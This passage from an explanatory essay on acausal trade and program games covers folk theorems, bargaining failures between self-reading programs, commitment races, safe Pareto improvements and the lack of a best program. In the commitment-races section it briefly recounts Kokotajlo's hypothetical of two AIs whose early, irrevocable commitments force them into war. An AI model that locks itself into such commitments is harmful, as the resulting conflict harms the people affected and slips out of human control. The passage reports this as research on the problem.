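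The participant who raised the problem of free-riding has a more basic doubt, that we "can't be very sure that acausal trade is even a thing", because every decision theory has serious flaws and none is a secure basis for deriving it. An opponent answers that you needn't solve ethics to know that murder is wrong. The opponent adds that evidential and updateless decision theory both seem to recommend acausal trade, and even causal reasoners can have grounds for it if they might be in a simulation, so it is enough if some powerful agents use one of these theories. Agreement among existing theories doesn't reassure the sceptic, because for the first fifty years of decision theory nobody thought updatelessness might be worth investigating.

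## Which bargain do such agents reach, and is any program best?

Even if A and B overcome all these difficulties and can each work out exactly how the other decides, they still have to settle the terms of trade. Programs that simulate each other, for example, can sustain an even trade that gives each side 2 points, but also a lopsided one that gives A 2.4 and B 1.2. Both sides do better under either trade than they would alone.

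### Almost any terms can be an equilibrium

Tennenholtz (2004) proved the original folk theorem for program games in *Program Equilibrium*. A program equilibrium can produce any outcome that players can reach by choosing independently, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold them to, and no program equilibrium gives a player less than that payoff.

The proof extends CliqueBot. Everyone submits the same program, which lists each player's part in the planned outcome and the harshest punishment for that player. The program compares all the submitted texts and, if they match, plays its part of the plan. If one player's text differs, the others punish that player, who then gets no more than the plan offered. The program contains no loops, so it always halts.

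In the game of forests and diamonds, the equilibria range from one that gives A 2.5 and B 1 to one that gives A 1 and B 2.5, and they include wasteful outcomes such as no trade.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, extend the result to outcomes that need a shared coin. In one of their games, two players each fight for a prize or give it up. A player who fights alone gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both fight they get 2 each, and if both give up they get nothing. Players who randomise separately can average at most 3.125 each, by each giving up three-eighths of the time. If a shared coin decided who gives up, they would average 5 each.

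They can make such a coin themselves. Each player submits a random number between 0 and 1 along with its program. The programs add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to decide who gives up. If either number is truly random, so is the result, so neither player can bias it. But each program has to read the other's number, so this method does not help A and B.

Choosing among so many equilibria is itself a problem. Kalai and colleagues compare it to an estate agent's office with a huge stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They will probably manage this if they can talk to each other, but it is hard to see how they would otherwise. Barasz and colleagues note that proof-based programs like FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining problem, but give no insight into how to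 solve it.

### Ten units to divide

Suppose A and B can divide 10 units of some benefit, but get nothing unless their programs agree on a split. Each submits a program that accepts a split if that split gives its own side at least 6 units and there is a proof that the other program accepts it too. Any split that A's program could accept leaves B with 4 or less, which B's program never accepts, so both sides get nothing.

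Each program can prove this about the other from its text. If both had insisted on at least 5 instead, then by the argument for two FairBots they would agree to an even split. If both had insisted on only at least 4, then by the same argument they would agree to any split from 6:4 to 4:6, and they would still have to pick one.

This failure does not come from self-reference, since two people who each write "6" on a slip of paper would also get nothing. Self-reference does cause the failure in an example from Kalai and colleagues, where two shops both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices keeps both promises. A rule can fix this by requiring each advertisement to give a definite price in response to every possible advertisement by the competitor, but no such rule removes the clash between two demands for 6.

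A player might still have good reason to submit such a program. The programs can read each other, but the players have to choose them before that happens. Suppose A thinks B's program will give way to a firm demand for 6 with probability y, and will otherwise insist on 6 itself. A can get 4 for certain by settling, or 6y on average by insisting, so insisting is better if y is above two-thirds. If B thinks the same about A, they both insist.

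In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) give a similar example in which two assistants fail to agree on a meeting time. They call the result a subjective equilibrium, because each player's program is the best choice given that player's beliefs, which may be wrong. The result isn't a program equilibrium, since either player would gain by settling for less, but players who have never met may not reach a program equilibrium.

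### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

One proposal is to accept an unfair offer only some of the time, rather than always or never. Suppose A proposes how to split 10, B accepts or rejects the split, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. B thinks 5 each is fair, but A offers 4 and keeps 6. If B accepts with probability just under 5/6, A averages just under 6 × 5/6 = 5, less than it would have got by making the fair offer. If A offers only 3, B accepts with probability just under 5/7, as in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, and A again averages just under 5.

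Always refusing would deter A too, but it would leave both with nothing if they honestly disagreed about what was fair. Suppose each believes it deserves 6. A offers B 4 and keeps 6, and B, who thinks A deserves only 4, accepts with probability just under 4/6. A then averages almost 4 and B almost 2.7. Both do worse than if they had split evenly and received 5 each, but better than the two stubborn programs, which got nothing.

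Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* gives a more general version. An agent should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would have done under the bargain the agent considers fair. Suppose the first player thinks 12 points each is fair, while the second thinks the first should get 11 and the second 13. They can settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. Each player then gets less than the other thinks fair for it, so neither has gained by its view of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises the idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

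A reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that each side should get what the other thinks it deserves. Two players dividing 10 who each claim 6 would then get 4 each and waste 2. Another reader objected that a slightly spiteful player could allow the other less at no loss to itself, because its own share would not depend on what it allowed. Yudkowsky's version deters this because each step away from fairness also reduces the payoff of the player who takes it.

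All these rules need a fair outcome to start from, and Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" way of finding one. The agents can't just choose the trade that gives them equal points, because A counts forests, B counts diamonds, and there is no common unit. If B counted each diamond as two points instead of one, its preferences would stay the same, but a different trade would give them equal points.

Game theorists have proposed solutions that don't depend on the units used to measure utility, but these can give different splits. Suppose B can use only 4 of the 10 units. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives A 6 and B 4. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 10 for A and 4 for B. That fraction is 5/7, so A gets about 7.1 and B about 2.9. If A insists on the second solution and B on the first,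 they demand about 11.1 units in total. The agents would need acausal norms of the kind Critch describes to choose between the solutions.

### Commitment races

An agent may also fix its demand before it has thought about fairness. In *The "Commitment Races" problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) calls agents who choose purely by expected consequences both bullies and cowards, because they make threats when they expect the victim to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve or crash. Likewise, if A has irrevocably demanded 9 of the 10 units and B knows it, B does best to take 1.

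Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean first in an agent's own line of reasoning, not first by the clock, since A and B have no contact. Each agent adapts to whatever commitments it has learned about so far, so A gains by fixing its demand before working out B's, provided that B works out A's demand before fixing its own. Predicting an opponent, which normally helps, can therefore be a disadvantage here. If both agents fix their demands before working out the other's, they both demand 9 and get nothing.

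Updateless agents face an acute form of this problem. An agent that becomes updateless in effect makes a great many commitments at once. It can't work out all their consequences, so it has to decide how long to think before becoming updateless. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit early to punishing bullies. One counts demanding more than the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into war.

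Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents may fail to foresee this and make better commitments, because they are under pressure to commit before thinking long enough to know better. B could also adopt the rule for unfair offers, which makes a demand for 9 worth less than 5 to A, but this deters A only if A considers B's rule before making its demand. Better access to code could help, but *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that it could also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

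Commitment races arise partly because each agent wants a larger share and partly because the regress of mutual prediction has no natural first move. Each agent can try to create one by stopping its reasoning early.

### Making a clash less harmful

Agents who can't agree on fair terms may still be able to limit the damage. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) studies changes that are certain to make at least one side better off and nobody worse off (a Pareto improvement), however the agents would otherwise have bargained.

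In their opening example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and both fear a war over it. Each has a representative whom it trusts to bargain well. The countries can jointly tell their representatives to use only certain options and to value the outcomes differently than the countries do. If the resulting game has the same structure as the original, the representatives should make the corresponding moves, but a clash now leads to something less destructive than war. The countries don't have to predict who would have backed down.

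This relies on assumptions about how the outcomes of different games correspond. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) develops a way to draw conclusions from such assumptions. Under some assumptions, finding a safe improvement is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

DiGiovanni and colleagues bring the idea into program games. They add a renegotiation step to whatever program a player would otherwise have used, which they call its default:

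1. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, play the default.
2. Otherwise, work out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If that would be wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, play it. If they don't, play the default.

They prove that no player expects to lose by adding some version of this step, if the players are certain that nobody will punish them for it. But the players still have to name the same improvement, which looks like the original bargaining problem again.

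DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each program name a set of acceptable outcomes. Suppose the only efficient splits are those from 6:4 to 4:6, and both sides demand 6. To avoid a clash, A's program accepts any outcome that gives A at most 6 and B at most 4, while B's program accepts any that gives B at most 6 and A at most 4. Both sets include the outcomes where neither side gets more than 4, so the programs choose 4 each. A gives up no bargaining power, because B gets no more than the 4 it would have got by accepting A's demand.

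In general, this method guarantees each side the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. This guarantee can be weak. If every split of the 10 units is possible, 10:0 and 0:10 are both efficient, so the guaranteed minimum is zero. The minimum is also zero in the game of forests and diamonds, where A can get 1 without trading. The guarantee matters when conflict is worse than surrender. For example, if a clash left each side 3 points worse off than it started, renegotiation would spare them both that loss. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the players may get no more than this minimum, because some beliefs lead them to reject every further improvement.

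The proof also assumes that each program can read the other and recognise the renegotiation step. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify only after the game in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, but A and B can't verify anything even then. Timing may also be a problem. DiGiovanni (2026) warns in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that agents might lock in commitments that rule out safe improvements.

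### No program is best against every opponent

A can't avoid all this by finding a program that does at least as well as any other against every possible partner, because Barasz and colleagues show that there isn't one. For any program X, there is an opponent Y that cooperates with every program except X. Submitting X against Y earns at most 1, while submitting any other program that defects against Y earns 3.

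Anderlini's and Canning's results came from the limits of computation, but this one doesn't. Y only has to compare its opponent's text with a stored copy of X. Even if X's author knew exactly what Y would do, the only remedy would be to submit a different program. Y punishes X just for being X, and an agent can reward or punish any feature of another's code in the same way.

Modal agents respond only to what they can prove about an opponent's behaviour, so they can't single out an opponent for its source code. But if two modal agents behave differently towards some modal opponent, a third modal agent exists that cooperates with one and defects against the other. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. CooperateBot therefore gets a payoff of 2 against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get 1.

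Which program is better therefore depends on its opponents. PrudentBot gets one point more than CooperateBot against every CooperateBot or DefectBot, and one point less against every TrollBot. They do equally well against FairBot. So in a population of these four opponents, PrudentBot is the better choice if CooperateBots and DefectBots together outnumber TrollBots. Barasz and colleagues don't expect anything like TrollBot to arise naturally, and suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough against the modal agents one might actually meet. They leave open whether some weaker definition of "best" could make this precise.

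Whether a program can be exploited also depends on which opponents it may face. JustBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with FairBot. Modal agents can't distinguish JustBot from FairBot, so none of them can exploit it. But a program that checks for FairBot's exact text can exploit JustBot by cooperating only with FairBot. JustBot will cooperate with that program, which will defect against JustBot.

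One obstacle comes from the limits of proof. Barasz and colleagues define a family of programs called WaitFairBot, one for each whole number K. In the levels used earlier to work out what modal agents do, WaitFairBot defects at every level up to K, whatever its opponent does. After that it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every level from K onwards. Up to level K it behaves exactly like DefectBot, so if K is large enough, an agent that defects against DefectBot will already be defecting by then, and WaitFairBot responds by defecting for good. This happens even though neither program is designed to seek a larger share or retaliate for past grievances. A program with stronger axioms may be able to wait longer, but every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.
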